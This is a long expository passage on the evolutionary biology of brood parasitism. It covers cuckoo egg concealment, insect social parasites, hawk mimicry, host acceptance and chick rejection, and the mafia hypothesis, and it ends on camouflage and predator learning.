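A host can't counter a hidden egg by changing its own eggs. Egg signatures work because they make a female's eggs differ more from the forgery, but a dark egg is hard to see because it resembles the nest lining, whatever the host's own eggs look like. Counting eggs would not help either, because the cuckoo usually removes one when she lays. The host could use a paler lining, widen the entrance to let in more light, or evolve better sight in the dark. But a wider entrance might also let in predators, and a paler lining would favour cuckoos with paler eggs.

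### Who is the egg hiding from?

If dark eggs evolved because hosts remove the ones they can see, hosts should remove a conspicuous foreign egg. Thorogood, Kilner and Rasmussen (2017), in *Grey Gerygone hosts are not egg rejecters*, tested this on the grey gerygone, a small songbird that builds a domed nest and is the shining bronze-cuckoo's only host in New Zealand. They first compared both species' eggs with the lining of ten nests. The cuckoo eggs differed more from the lining in colour than the host's did (a median of 1.17 against 0.32) but much less in brightness (4.25 against 7.96). The cuckoo eggs were therefore less conspicuous overall, and birds probably rely more on brightness in dim light.

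The researchers then put a clay egg in each of 20 nests. Some were as dark as an average cuckoo egg, some were about twice as bright, and some were white. The gerygones removed none of them, and they removed no real cuckoo eggs from other nests.

Cuckoos later laid in four of the 20 nests. They removed the clay egg from three and a host egg from the fourth. Thorogood and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.017 that random removal would produce this result, but they counted only the three nests that lost the clay egg. If cuckoos choose at random, the chance that they take the clay egg from at least three of the four nests is about 0.07. The experiment suggests that cuckoos single out foreign eggs, but the clay eggs they took included dark ones, so it does not suggest that a dark colour protects an egg from them.

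The evidence that dark eggs are protected from other cuckoos is better for the little bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises the large-billed gerygone. Gloag, Keller and Langmore (2014), in *Cryptic cuckoo eggs hide from competing cuckoos*, found that visiting cuckoos were about five times as likely to take a conspicuous painted egg as a dark one. The hosts removed painted eggs, including some about as dark as real cuckoo eggs, at only 4 of 23 nests, and never removed a real cuckoo egg. These results answer, for one species, Davies's 1999 objection that nobody had shown Australian cuckoos choosing which egg to remove.

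Hiding an egg also protects it from a rival cuckoo better than matching the host's eggs does. If four eggs look identical and the rival takes one at random, a perfect copy has a 25% chance of being taken. If the cuckoo's egg is hidden instead, and the rival is five times as likely to take any particular visible egg, the hidden egg's risk is 1 in 16, or about 6%.

How much this matters depends on how often a second cuckoo visits. Observers found more than one cuckoo egg in only 2 of 89 parasitised gerygone nests in New Zealand, compared with about 8% of 870 nests used by the same cuckoo species in an Australian survey. Thorogood and colleagues infer that competition in New Zealand is weak. But a second cuckoo that removes the first one's egg leaves only its own, so these counts are too low if cuckoos are as choosy as the experiments suggest. The four visits to 20 nests with clay eggs suggest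 a much higher rate, although that sample is tiny. The New Zealand cuckoo's eggs also vary a lot, and some are as conspicuous as the host's. That fits weak competition, since dark shells may slow the embryo's growth and a cuckoo with few rivals would gain little from them.

### Do hidden eggs survive in open nests?

Most hosts of the common cuckoo build open cups, where shadow hides eggs less well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Common cuckoo females remove more conspicuous eggs during parasitism*, tested whether being hard to see still protects an egg there. They tied old nests a metre from active nests of Oriental reed warblers, painted the insides black or white, and put two white and two black clay eggs in each. Cuckoos laid in 34 of the 72 decoys, usually removing a clay egg.

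Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*, gave the hosts a similar choice. They placed two old nests lined with black wool, one with a white clay egg and the other with a black egg, half a metre from a warbler's own nest and recorded which the warblers attacked first.

| Who chose | Lining | White egg taken or attacked first | Black egg taken or attacked first | Neither |
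|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos | Black | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Cuckoos | White | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Warblers | Black | 22 | 8 | 8 |

Both groups of researchers interpret their results as support for hiding, but the results from white-lined nests cast doubt on this. White eggs were far more conspicuous than black eggs against a black lining, but the two were about equally conspicuous against a white one. If cuckoos were choosing the more conspicuous eggs, they should have shown no preference in the white-lined nests, but they favoured white eggs there by almost the same ratio. The simplest explanation is that they prefer white eggs, perhaps because the eggs they usually see are whitish with brown spots. The evidence for this preference is only moderate. If cuckoos had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the combined 19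 to 7 about 3% of the time.

Ma and colleagues used no white lining, so a dislike of white eggs would explain their result equally well. They suggest that hidden eggs may work less well than mimicry against hosts with open nests, and cite several studies in which changing the light or the contrast between egg and nest did not affect rejection. *Cryptic eggs are rejected less frequently by a cuckoo host* also found that Oriental reed warblers reject hidden eggs less often. The case for hidden eggs is therefore reasonable in domed nests but still weak in open ones.

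When the eggs are natural, common cuckoos may not choose which one to remove. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which females removed eggs at random, and they suggest that when a rival's egg closely matches the host's, a cuckoo can't find it in the few seconds she has.

### Insects without a badge

Ants, social wasps and bumblebees also have brood parasites. Typically a parasitic queen enters a colony, kills or dominates the resident queen, and leaves the workers to raise her offspring. The workers recognise one another mainly by scent. A waxy layer of hydrocarbons covers an insect's body and keeps it from drying out, and the blend differs between species and between colonies of the same species. Colony members share their blend by grooming and feeding each other. A worker touches a newcomer with her antennae, compares its scent with the blend she has learned, much as a warbler judges an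 egg, and may attack if the two differ too much.

Parasites get past this check in three main ways. Some make the host's blend of hydrocarbons before they enter the colony. Cuckoo bumblebees that specialise on one host carry hydrocarbons much like that host's, and caterpillars of the Alcon blue butterfly smell enough like ant grubs that ants carry them home and feed them. But these parasites can match the host species without matching the particular colony they enter, just as a cuckoo's egg can match the average drongo egg without matching those in the nest where it is laid.

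Other parasites acquire the blend from the colony. A young queen of the slave-making ant *Polyergus breviceps* bites and licks the host queen while killing her, and then carries much of the dead queen's scent. Bagnères and colleagues reported in 1996 that a parasitic paper wasp, *Polistes atrimandibularis*, loses the compounds characteristic of its own species after taking over a nest and comes to match its host. Acquiring the scent this way lets a parasite match the particular colony it has invaded, but it has to survive there until its scent has changed.

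The third way is to carry almost no hydrocarbons, a strategy biologists call chemical insignificance. Such a parasite has little scent for workers to recognise as foreign. It can also take on the colony's scent once inside, so the second and third methods often work together.

Colonies tolerate blank insects because their own newly emerged workers are almost blank too, and take hours or days to acquire the badge. Researchers can often move these young workers into a strange colony without provoking an attack. A colony that attacked every blank insect would kill the young workers it needs to replace its old ones, which could harm it as much as a parasite would. Workers therefore can't use blankness as a warning unless they combine it with another clue, such as the newcomer's size or its arrival from outside.

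The way some ants judge scent may also protect blank insects. Guerrieri and colleagues fed carpenter ants synthetic hydrocarbons and reported in 2009 that workers attacked nestmates carrying an unfamiliar compound but not those lacking a familiar one. If ants react only to unfamiliar compounds, a blank intruder carries nothing that would provoke an attack. However, only one of the three classes of hydrocarbon they tested provoked attacks.

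In a 2011 review of brood parasitism in birds and insects, Rebecca Kilner and Naomi Langmore predicted that hosts of parasites with little to recognise should evolve simpler signatures. They reasoned that few parasites are completely blank, and that a trace of foreign scent should stand out more against a simple host scent than a complex one. Hosts of mimics should instead evolve more varied signatures, as drongos and prinias have. Kilner and Langmore also judged that hosts usually lose to hidden parasites.

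They tested the prediction with a rough comparison of 78 ant species, but this can't settle whether it is true. Related species inherit similar blends, so the 78 species are far fewer than 78 independent cases. The number of compounds chemists find depends partly on their methods, and a species with no known parasite may just be poorly studied. Parasites might also prefer hosts whose badges were already simple, which would produce the same pattern without any response by the hosts.

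A later study of paper wasps found evidence against the prediction. Lorenzi, Azzani and Bagnères concluded in 2014 that parasitism favours more complex colony signatures, which carry more information. But the parasite of those wasps comes to match its host, and a complex signature is a sensible defence against mimicry. A fairer test would compare hosts whose parasites stay blank with hosts whose parasites copy them. A simpler signature also wouldn't protect a colony from a completely blank intruder if workers respond only to unfamiliar compounds.

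### Keeping the visit secret

A reed warbler that has seen a cuckoo becomes much more suspicious of its clutch, which puts even a hidden or well-matched egg at greater risk. Cuckoos reduce this risk by laying within seconds, but their haste also makes them easy to fool. In the experiment with painted nests, cuckoos laid 34 times in old, unused nests and never in the active warbler nests a metre away. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cuckoos reached the decoys first because these hung slightly higher, or that warbler attacks left the cuckoos too little time to check.

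A cuckoo that fails to stay hidden may still benefit from looking like a hawk. The review *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites* (2021) lists three possible benefits. Hosts may flee and leave the nest unguarded, be too afraid to mob the cuckoo, or watch for danger to themselves instead of checking their eggs. Parasitic cuckoos are more likely to look like birds of prey than cuckoos that raise their own young, and the resemblance seems to have evolved after parasitism did.

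Davies and Welbergen tested the effect of the barred breast that common cuckoos share with sparrowhawks. Barred breasts kept tits, which are not hosts, away from dummy cuckoos, and reed warblers mobbed the dummies more when the researchers hid the barring. The resemblance protects cuckoos only partly, because warblers still mobbed them about three times as intensely as they mobbed hawks. Warblers also learn from their neighbours to recognise grey cuckoos, which gives reddish-brown female cuckoos an advantage while they are rare.

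The female cuckoo visits the nest secretively but often calls straight afterwards. Her call resembles a sparrowhawk's, and recordings of the two alarm small birds to a similar degree. After hearing it, reed warblers rejected fewer foreign eggs and great reed warblers mobbed less. The call may therefore distract hosts when they would otherwise inspect the clutch. Hosts may also find it hard to learn to ignore the call, since it is brief and they may not see the bird that made it. Nobody has shown whether it also helps cuckoos reach nests.

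Looking like a hawk should help a cuckoo only against hosts that avoid hawks, but fork-tailed drongos, a host of the African cuckoo, attack them. In *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023) put painted dummies of a cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a dove near 93 drongo nests in Zambia and counted the drongos' dives in five minutes. Drongos mobbed both the cuckoo and the hawk heavily, and in a later trial they knocked the head off a hawk dummy within two minutes. The fitted equation estimates that, at the start of incubation, the hawk attracted a little under half as many dives as the cuckoo, a difference that may be due to chance (*P* = 0.14), and the dove only about 7% as many as the cuckoo.

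Drongos mobbed both the cuckoo and the hawk less as the nest aged, but they mobbed a rubber snake, tested in a second year, much more. A cuckoo is dangerous only early in nesting, so Attwood and colleagues suggest that drongos may treat hawks more like cuckoos than like predators. If so, the cuckoo has changed how drongos respond to the hawks it mimics. The cuckoo may benefit from choosing such an aggressive host, because 20.2% of drongo nests survived, compared with 13.7% of nests of tchagras and 9.8% of those of dark-capped bulbuls, which nest in similar places. There were too few cuckoo chicks to test whether they share this advantage.

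The female cuckoo finch looks like the females of several harmless African weavers, including the southern red bishop. Bird surveys record these weavers at least ten times as often as cuckoo finches. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, compared museum skins to test whether the likeness was simply inherited. The cuckoo finch's closest relatives are the *Vidua* finches, which live in the same grasslands, but her plumage was closer to that of the weavers in both colour and pattern. The difference in colour was modest, at 2.86 just-noticeable units from the weavers and 3.92 from the *Vidua* finches.

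Researchers showed dummy birds to 15 pairs of tawny-flanked prinias, 1.5 m from the nest. The prinias gave as many alarm calls to a female bishop as to a female cuckoo finch and mobbed both for about the same length of time, but they reacted much less to males of either species. In a second experiment, 51 pairs each saw one dummy and then received another prinia's egg. They rejected an egg at 58% of nests after seeing a female cuckoo finch, 62.5% after a female bishop and 39% after a male bishop.

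The prinias apparently can't tell a female cuckoo finch from a female bishop and treat both as parasites. The likeness therefore gives the cuckoo finch no detectable benefit at the nest, but it harms the hosts. At two nests where the prinias had seen a harmless bishop, they threw out one of their own eggs. About 19% of prinia nests at the site receive a cuckoo finch egg, so such caution may be worthwhile there. The likeness might still protect cuckoo finches where parasitism is rarer.

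Feeney and colleagues think the disguise may also work at a greater distance, because cuckoo finches have to watch for nests in open grassland, where a bird that looks like a common weaver might go unnoticed. The team had planned to test this by comparing how prinias reacted to female and male cuckoo finches farther from the nest, but the prinias hardly reacted to the male even close up, which left the team without a comparison.

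## Why do some hosts accept an obvious impostor?

Reed warblers can notice a faint difference between two speckled eggs. Yet a warbler that lets a cuckoo's egg hatch goes on to feed the chick, even though its mouth is much brighter and redder than those of the warbler's own young and it grows to six times the warbler's weight. Dunnocks accept even the cuckoo's egg, which is spotted brown while their own are plain turquoise.

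Acceptance like this is common. Davies compared experiments in which researchers put eggs unlike the host's own into nests. Many of the species tested were hosts of cowbirds, American brood parasites whose chicks often grow up beside the host's.

| Species tested | Reject up to 25% of odd eggs | Reject 26–75% | Reject more than 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 cuckoo hosts (Europe and Africa) | 15 | 17 | 26 |
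| 51 cowbird hosts (North and South America) | 27 | 5 | 19 |

These counts are rough because the researchers used different artificial eggs and some species behave differently from place to place. But a good explanation has to account for both the many hosts that accept foreign eggs and the shortage of cowbird hosts that reject them at intermediate rates.

### Has there been enough time?

Evolutionary lag, in which hosts have not yet evolved a defence, is most plausible when parasitism is rare or recent. Suppose the tendency to reject obviously foreign eggs starts in one bird in 10,000 and offspring inherit it from one parent. Suppose also that these birds never remove an egg by mistake, and that after removing a foreign egg they are left with 2.5 of their original four eggs, the average for reed warblers. If cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, half the population will reject after about 60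 generations. At 5% it takes about 280 generations, and at 1% about 1,500.

Brown-headed cowbirds spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests, and they must have met many new hosts. Hosoi and Rothstein, whose work Davies describes, found that grassland and scrub species, which have lived with cowbirds for a long time, rejected more than forest species that met them recently. Among the long-standing hosts, larger species, which lose fewer of their own young to a cowbird chick, rejected less than smaller ones. Among the recent hosts, rejection was unrelated to these losses. This is the expected result if selection shapes rejection to fit its costs and benefits but needs time to do so.

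Evolutionary lag can also explain the gap in the table. Cowbirds usually parasitise their hosts more heavily than cuckoos do, so rejection should spread quickly once it appears. At any one time, few species will be halfway through the change.

The case for lag in dunnocks is weaker. They suffer about as much parasitism in Britain as hosts that do reject, so the rarity of parasitism can't explain why they accept. Either cuckoos adopted dunnocks more recently, or dunnocks have lacked the inherited variation that rejection needs. Both explanations are possible, but they could be offered for any host that accepts. Davies proposed an independent test. If lag is the explanation, the genetically youngest host races of cuckoo should have the least discriminating hosts and the worst egg mimicry.

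Observed increases in rejection don't show how fast hosts evolve. Magpies in Spain increased their rejection of odd eggs by 28% in nine years, while the share of their nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60%. Individual magpies may have adjusted their behaviour to the growing risk of parasitism, as reed warblers at Wicken Fen seem to have done when their risk fell.

### Could accepting be the better policy?

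Alternatively, acceptance may be an equilibrium, in which a host that rejected would do no better. In 1993 Takasu and colleagues modelled how a gene for egg rejection and the population of a specialist cuckoo change together. In their model, no host rejects at first, and cuckoos multiply. Rejection then spreads and cuckoos decline, until parasitism may fall to the rate at which the losses from rejecting equal the gains. Rejecters and accepters then do equally well, so the population can remain a mixture of both.

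Takasu extended the model in 1998 to a parasite that uses many hosts, as the brown-headed cowbird does. The hosts that lose most evolve rejection, which reduces the number of cowbirds, so the other hosts are parasitized less before rejection becomes advantageous for them. This can leave many species that reject, many that accept and few in between. The model produces the pattern in the table without evolutionary lag, so that pattern doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

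Both models work only if rejecting eggs can harm the host. Some hosts throw out their own eggs by mistake, and this risk explains why reed warblers accept good copies. But a host that never confuses the two kinds of egg loses none of its own in an unparasitized nest, so its break-even parasitism rate is zero. A dunnock should be able to tell a brown cuckoo egg from its own turquoise ones, and it would gain by removing the cuckoo egg however rare cuckoos were, as long as some of its own eggs survived the removal.

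Other costs might explain acceptance in some species. Cowbird hosts with small bills struggle to remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they must either desert the nest or accept the egg. Deserting is worse if nest sites are scarce, food declines later in the season, or the host can raise some of its own young beside the cowbird. A host in this position might accept an egg it knows is foreign. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, also distinguish between recognising an egg and acting on it. Among common cuckoo hosts, however, Davies and Brooke found no relation between how often a species rejects eggs and how able it is to eject them.

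Learning also prevents a population from rejecting every foreign egg. A bird that finds a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch may learn that egg as one of its own and accept others like it for life. Before the clutch-swapping experiments described earlier, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992) suggested in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* that young birds' greater tolerance might be part of an equilibrium. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* also concludes that inexperienced hosts accept foreign eggs while older ones distinguish eggs more finely. But learning can explain only a minority of accepters where cuckoos are uncommon, and dunnocks show no rejection at any age the experiments sampled.

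### Why learning can turn a parent against its own chicks

In 1993 Arnon Lotem showed that the learning rule that works for eggs fails for chicks if the parasite kills the rest of the brood. Parents following this rule would learn what their young look like from their first brood and afterwards reject any chick that looks different. If a cuckoo had evicted the eggs from that first nest, the parents would see only the cuckoo chick and would then reject their own chicks in every later brood, a mistake called misimprinting.

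In a simplified version of the argument, let *p* be the chance that a nest ends up with a cuckoo chick and *n* the number of broods in a parent's life. Count a normal brood as 1 and a brood lost to a cuckoo as 0. A parent that accepts every chick raises an average of $n(1-p)$ broods of its own over its life.

A parent that learned correctly can reject a cuckoo chick. Its own eggs are already gone, so it saves only part of a brood's worth, *r*, for example by nesting again sooner. A parent that learned the cuckoo gets nothing, ever. The average for a parent that learns is therefore

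$$(1-p)\,[\,1+(n-1)(1-p+pr)\,]$$

which is lower than the average for the accepting parent by

$$(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-r)$$

This shortfall is positive whenever *r* is less than 1, so learning loses at every level of parasitism and for every length of life. This is because, in a later brood, learning helps if the first brood had no cuckoo and this one does, and does harm if the first had a cuckoo and this one does not. Each case has probability $p(1-p)$, but the host gains only part of a brood in the first case and loses a whole brood in the second.

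A parasitised first clutch contains the host's own eggs as well as the cuckoo's, so a parent that learns to accept both will fail to reject cuckoo eggs later but won't throw out its own. The table gives the number of young raised over four broods, assuming that a brood without a cuckoo produces three young and that each correct rejection of an egg or chick saves half a brood. These numbers are only for illustration.

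| Nests with a cuckoo | Accept everything | Learn eggs from the first clutch | Learn chicks from the first brood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

So a warbler can judge eggs carefully but feed chicks indiscriminately without any evolutionary lag. Both behaviours are the better policy if parents can recognise chicks only by learning and don't correct what they learned the first time.

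Lotem's argument also predicts that hosts should reject odd chicks if the parasite's chick grows up beside their own, because parents would then learn both kinds, as they do with eggs, and learning could benefit them. The parasites should in turn evolve to resemble the host's young. *Vidua* finches fit this well, since their chicks grow up in mixed broods and copy the mouth patterns and colours of the host's chicks. But Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts*, point out that hosts of non-evicting parasites, such as cowbirds, generally fail to reject chicks too. Lotem's argument can't account for these hosts, though they also have less to gain from rejection, since they lose only part of the brood.

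### Getting fed once accepted

A host that accepts any chick may still feed it too little. Davies, Kilner and Noble put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests, and the warblers brought them less food than a cuckoo chick. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo chick's begging call, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they fed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

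A cuckoo chick's call is very rapid and sounds like a full nest of warbler chicks. Warbler parents judge how much food to bring by sight and sound, and the call seems to make up for the cuckoo having only one open mouth to show them. They feed a cuckoo chick at about the rate they would feed an average brood of their own, although they can work harder for a short time. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might do worse if it drove its foster parents beyond a rate they can keep up.

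### Hosts that reject chicks

Some hosts reject the chicks of parasites that kill the whole brood. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, desert about 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks, leaving them to die. In 2010 Sato and colleagues described large-billed gerygones in northern Australia throwing living cuckoo chicks out of the nest. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, calls this ejection an entirely new kind of host defence, because earlier experiments had found only desertion.

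These birds can escape Lotem's trap if they don't depend on remembering their first brood. Grim and colleagues had made this point about reed warblers, which also deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks in one study. A parent could give up on any brood that needs more food than a normal brood does at fledging. It would never have to learn what a chick looks like, so a cuckoo in the first nest could not mislead it. Fairy-wrens appear to use another simple cue, whether a chick is alone in the nest, as a cuckoo always is after evicting the others.

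Simple cues produce mistakes of their own, because a normal brood sometimes shrinks to one chick. If *f* is the share of its own broods that a parent wrongly deserts, and it recovers the same share *r* of a brood by nesting again in either case, deserting pays when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,f\,(1-r)$$

If 20% of nests contain a cuckoo chick and a second attempt recovers half a brood (*r* = 0.5), a parent that deserts cuckoo chicks gains even if it also deserts up to a quarter of its own broods by mistake. If only 5% of nests are parasitised, the limit falls to about one in 19. If the breeding season is long and a second attempt recovers 80% of a brood, the limit at 5% parasitism rises to about one in five. Breeding seasons of five months are not unusual in Australia, which may partly explain why several of the known cases of chick rejection are there.

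Fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia seem to avoid misimprinting on cuckoo chicks, though how they do so is still partly unexplained. Their own chicks are either bright or dark, sometimes within the same brood, while the bronze-cuckoo's chicks at the study sites are always bright. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that parents threw out the cuckoo chicks and never their own, whatever the colour of the brood. Yet bright and dark gerygone chicks differ more from each other than the cuckoo chick differs from the bright ones. Parents that relied on appearance alone should sometimes err, particularly with a mixed brood, so gerygones probably use cues from other senses too, but nobody has identified them.

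### Parasite chicks that resemble the host's

Once hosts reject odd chicks, selection should favour cuckoos whose chicks look or sound right. The chicks of Queensland's bronze-cuckoos match the young of whichever gerygone raises them. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks match their hosts' young by changing their calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how newly hatched chicks call like fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. When researchers moved chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the cuckoos altered the length and pitch range of their calls over the following days until the calls closely resembled those of thornbill chicks.

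A parasitic chick may sound like its host's young for reasons other than pressure from host rejection. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which more than half of the parasitic species with described begging calls sounded somewhat like their hosts. Some of these calls may protect the chick from rejection, but others may just prompt parents of that host species to bring food, as the common cuckoo's imitation of a brood does.

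Redondo and colleagues tried to separate the two in Levaillant's cuckoo, an African species whose chicks grow up beside the host's. Its hosts, babblers, live in groups and feed the young cuckoo for several weeks after it leaves the nest. The researchers used a statistical classifier on 2,552 call elements to compare cuckoos with the babblers that raised them. For cuckoos raised by brown babblers, the main West African host, the classifier assigned about 91% of the brief calls between feeds to that host. Their calls during feeding showed no such match, and cuckoos raised by a less common host showed little match in either type of call.

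If the calls served to get food, one would expect the match during feeding. Redondo and colleagues think the calls help the cuckoo keep its place in the group, and they filmed babblers attacking fledgling cuckoos. But the study had recordings of only a few birds, and the classifier treated every call as independent, so the 91% may partly reflect individual birds' voices.

### How one defence blocks or helps another

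A host that rejects most foreign eggs rarely meets a parasite's chick, so it would gain little from rejecting chicks. Such strategy-blocking could explain why most hosts defend themselves only at the egg stage. For example, African cuckoos parasitise 17.3% of fork-tailed drongo nests. If drongos rejected no eggs, each of those nests could hold a cuckoo chick, and by the inequality above, with *r* at one half, drongos could tolerate wrongly deserting about 21% of their own broods. If they reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs, as Lund and colleagues predicted, only about 1% of nests would hold a cuckoo chick, and the tolerable error rate would fall to about 1%.

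Chick rejection should therefore evolve mostly in hosts that can't detect the parasite's egg. The Australian cases fit this. The little bronze-cuckoo's dark egg is hard to see in the gerygone's dim nest, and Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays eggs that closely match its hosts' eggs. Dunnocks and English reed warblers do not fit. Dunnocks accept every egg and reed warblers accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, yet Davies and Brooke found that common cuckoo hosts accept any foreign chick. Egg rejection can't be what blocked a strong defence against chicks in these birds. The rarity of parasitism is a more likely reason, perhaps together with the problem of learning that Lotem identified. Only one British reed warbler nest in twenty holds an accepted cuckoo egg, so rejecting chicks would help these birds only if they very rarely rejected their own.

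One defence can also make another more worthwhile. Kilner and Langmore called this strategy-facilitation in their 2011 review. A warbler that watches for cuckoos and mobs them also learns when its nest is at risk, and can then judge its eggs more strictly, as the warblers that saw a dummy cuckoo did. Some hosts also reject chicks more readily when they have seen adult cuckoos nearby. Information from the earlier defence reduces errors in the later one, making the later defence worthwhile at levels of parasitism where it otherwise would not be.

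Kilner and Langmore proposed that hosts build up several lines of defence where facilitation outweighs blocking and keep a single line where it does not. This is plausible but easy to apply after the fact, because the same first defence can both reduce the number of parasites that reach the second stage (blocking) and improve the host's judgement at that stage (facilitation). Predicting which effect matters more would require measuring both in the same host.

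### Do parasites punish rejection?

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi suggested that parasites might return to destroy the broods of hosts that reject their eggs, which would leave hosts better off accepting the eggs. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. In 1995 Soler and colleagues reported experimental support for it in Spanish magpies, whose nests were more likely to lose their contents after researchers had removed the great spotted cuckoo's egg.

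The most controlled test is on brown-headed cowbirds. In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) studied prothonotary warblers, which nest in holes, in the flooded forests of southern Illinois. They mounted nest-boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators and varied the entrance size to let cowbirds in or keep them out. Because the warblers accept cowbird eggs, the researchers removed the eggs themselves.

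| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds enter? | Nests | Nests robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Left in place | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Removed by researchers | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

The best evidence that cowbirds did the damage is that nests they could not enter escaped it. Cowbirds could reach another 17 clutches, but these also escaped, and the warblers had started them after cowbirds stopped laying for the year. Nests from which the researchers removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer warblers than nests where they left it. Twenty females lost a nest and nested again, and 85% of their new nests received a cowbird egg, compared with 36% of other nests in the same period.

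Given those figures, a cowbird can also gain by destroying a nest that no longer holds its egg, since the warblers start again and give it another chance to lay. Hoover and Robinson call the destruction of unparasitised nests for this purpose farming, and they regard the rise from 20% at those nests to 56% at nests whose cowbird egg was removed as retaliation on top of it. But both rates could arise if cowbirds simply destroy any nest they know of that lacks their egg. They would destroy the emptied nests more often because they must already have found them to lay there, whereas they may never have found some of the unparasitised ones. Either way, rejecting the egg brings the host a heavy loss.

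Whether the threat makes acceptance pay depends on what an accepting host keeps. Let *a* be the number of its own young that a host raises beside the parasite, *e* the number it raises if it rejects and nothing happens, *v* what it gets from a second attempt, and *m* the chance of retaliation. Accepting pays when

$$a > (1-m)\,e + m\,v$$

With *m* at 0.56, *e* at 4 and *v* at 1, a host does better by accepting only if it keeps more than about 2.3 of its own young. Hosts of the common cuckoo keep none, so *a* is zero and accepting would not benefit them however often cuckoos retaliated. The mafia hypothesis can apply to magpies and many cowbird hosts, but it can't explain why a dunnock or warbler feeds a giant cuckoo chick.

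Some results from other populations don't support the mafia hypothesis, even where it could work. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, examined records of dark-eyed juncos, another host that accepts brown-headed cowbird eggs, and found that removing the eggs did not lead to retaliation. Hoover and Robinson acknowledge that programmes to reduce cowbird numbers often haven't changed nest predation. They also note that cowbirds can find and revisit nest-boxes much more easily than hidden open nests, so their site may have shown the behaviour at its strongest. They compared single nests and didn't measure how many young each pair raised over a whole season.

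Mathematical models suggest why retaliation might appear in some places and not others. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) reports that retaliation evolves when hosts change their behaviour after an attack. Retaliating doesn't save the rejected egg, but it makes the parasite's later eggs safer if the host has learned to accept. If every host already accepts unconditionally, checking on nests is wasted effort and retaliation declines. Hosts can then do well by accepting only when attacked. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (2016), by the same researchers, adds parasites that farm, and in that model hosts can also do well by rejecting outright. Host and parasite behaviour can both cycle in these models, so a study lasting a few years might catch a population at any point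 in the cycle.

### Living with the parasite

A host that can't keep parasites out might breed in a way that reduces the harm they do, which biologists call tolerance. Michael and Lesley Brooker argued that this is true of the splendid fairy-wren, which they studied in Western Australia for 17 years. Young fairy-wrens stay on their parents' territory until at least the following year, and the territory has room for a limited number. A pair that raises its own young early is less likely to nest again that season, while a pair that raises a cuckoo first has time to try again and can finish the year with as many young as its neighbours.

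This reduces how much a host loses by raising a cuckoo, but Davies objects that it still loses something, since a fairy-wren that rejected the cuckoo could save itself the work of feeding it. As the inequality for chick rejection showed, a long season also reduces what a host loses by abandoning a cuckoo chick and starting again, so it supports rejection as well as tolerance.

Laying smaller clutches could be another form of tolerance, but the model and species comparison in Medina et al. (2017) point the other way. Earlier researchers, writing about the superb fairy-wren, proposed that hosts whose whole brood dies when a cuckoo hatches might do better to lay many small clutches than a few large ones, because each cuckoo would then destroy fewer eggs. Medina et al. found that hosts lay clutches no smaller than those of other birds, and that the hosts that lose most to parasites lay larger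 ones.

If cuckoos parasitize a fraction $p$ of nests and destroy the whole clutch whatever its size, a clutch of *c* eggs has an average value of $(1-p)c$. Parasitism reduces the value of every clutch by the same proportion, so it does not favour smaller clutches unless they leave time for more breeding attempts. Heavy parasitism also lowers the value of surviving to breed again, because cuckoos may take the later broods too. This favours putting more effort into the present clutch and laying more eggs in it.

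## Can predators learn to see through camouflage, and does the prey keep up?

A host inspecting its clutch only has to judge a cuckoo's egg that is already in front of it, but a bird hunting moths on tree trunks must first find one. If the bird overlooks a moth, it moves on without learning that it missed one. It does learn from the moths it finds, and moths that look different from those are then more likely to survive, so learning by the predator can drive evolution in the prey.

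### How camouflage works on the viewer

Many camouflaged animals share the colours and patterns of the surface they rest on, which biologists call background matching. But even a well-matched moth has an outline where its pattern meets the bark's, and eyes are good at detecting continuous edges. Disruptive coloration hides the outline with strongly contrasting markings that run to the edge of the body. Some patches merge with the background while others stand out, so the viewer sees unrelated fragments instead of a moth.

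Some biologists think a small bright mark away from the edge of an animal's body can also distract predators from the animal's outline. The white "comma" on the wing of the comma butterfly is the usual example. In one experiment, captive birds attacked butterflies with the mark less often than those whose mark the researchers had painted over. Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens (2018) point out in *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images* that the butterflies were in plain view, so the birds may simply have avoided an unfamiliar mark. Researchers found no effect in a field test.

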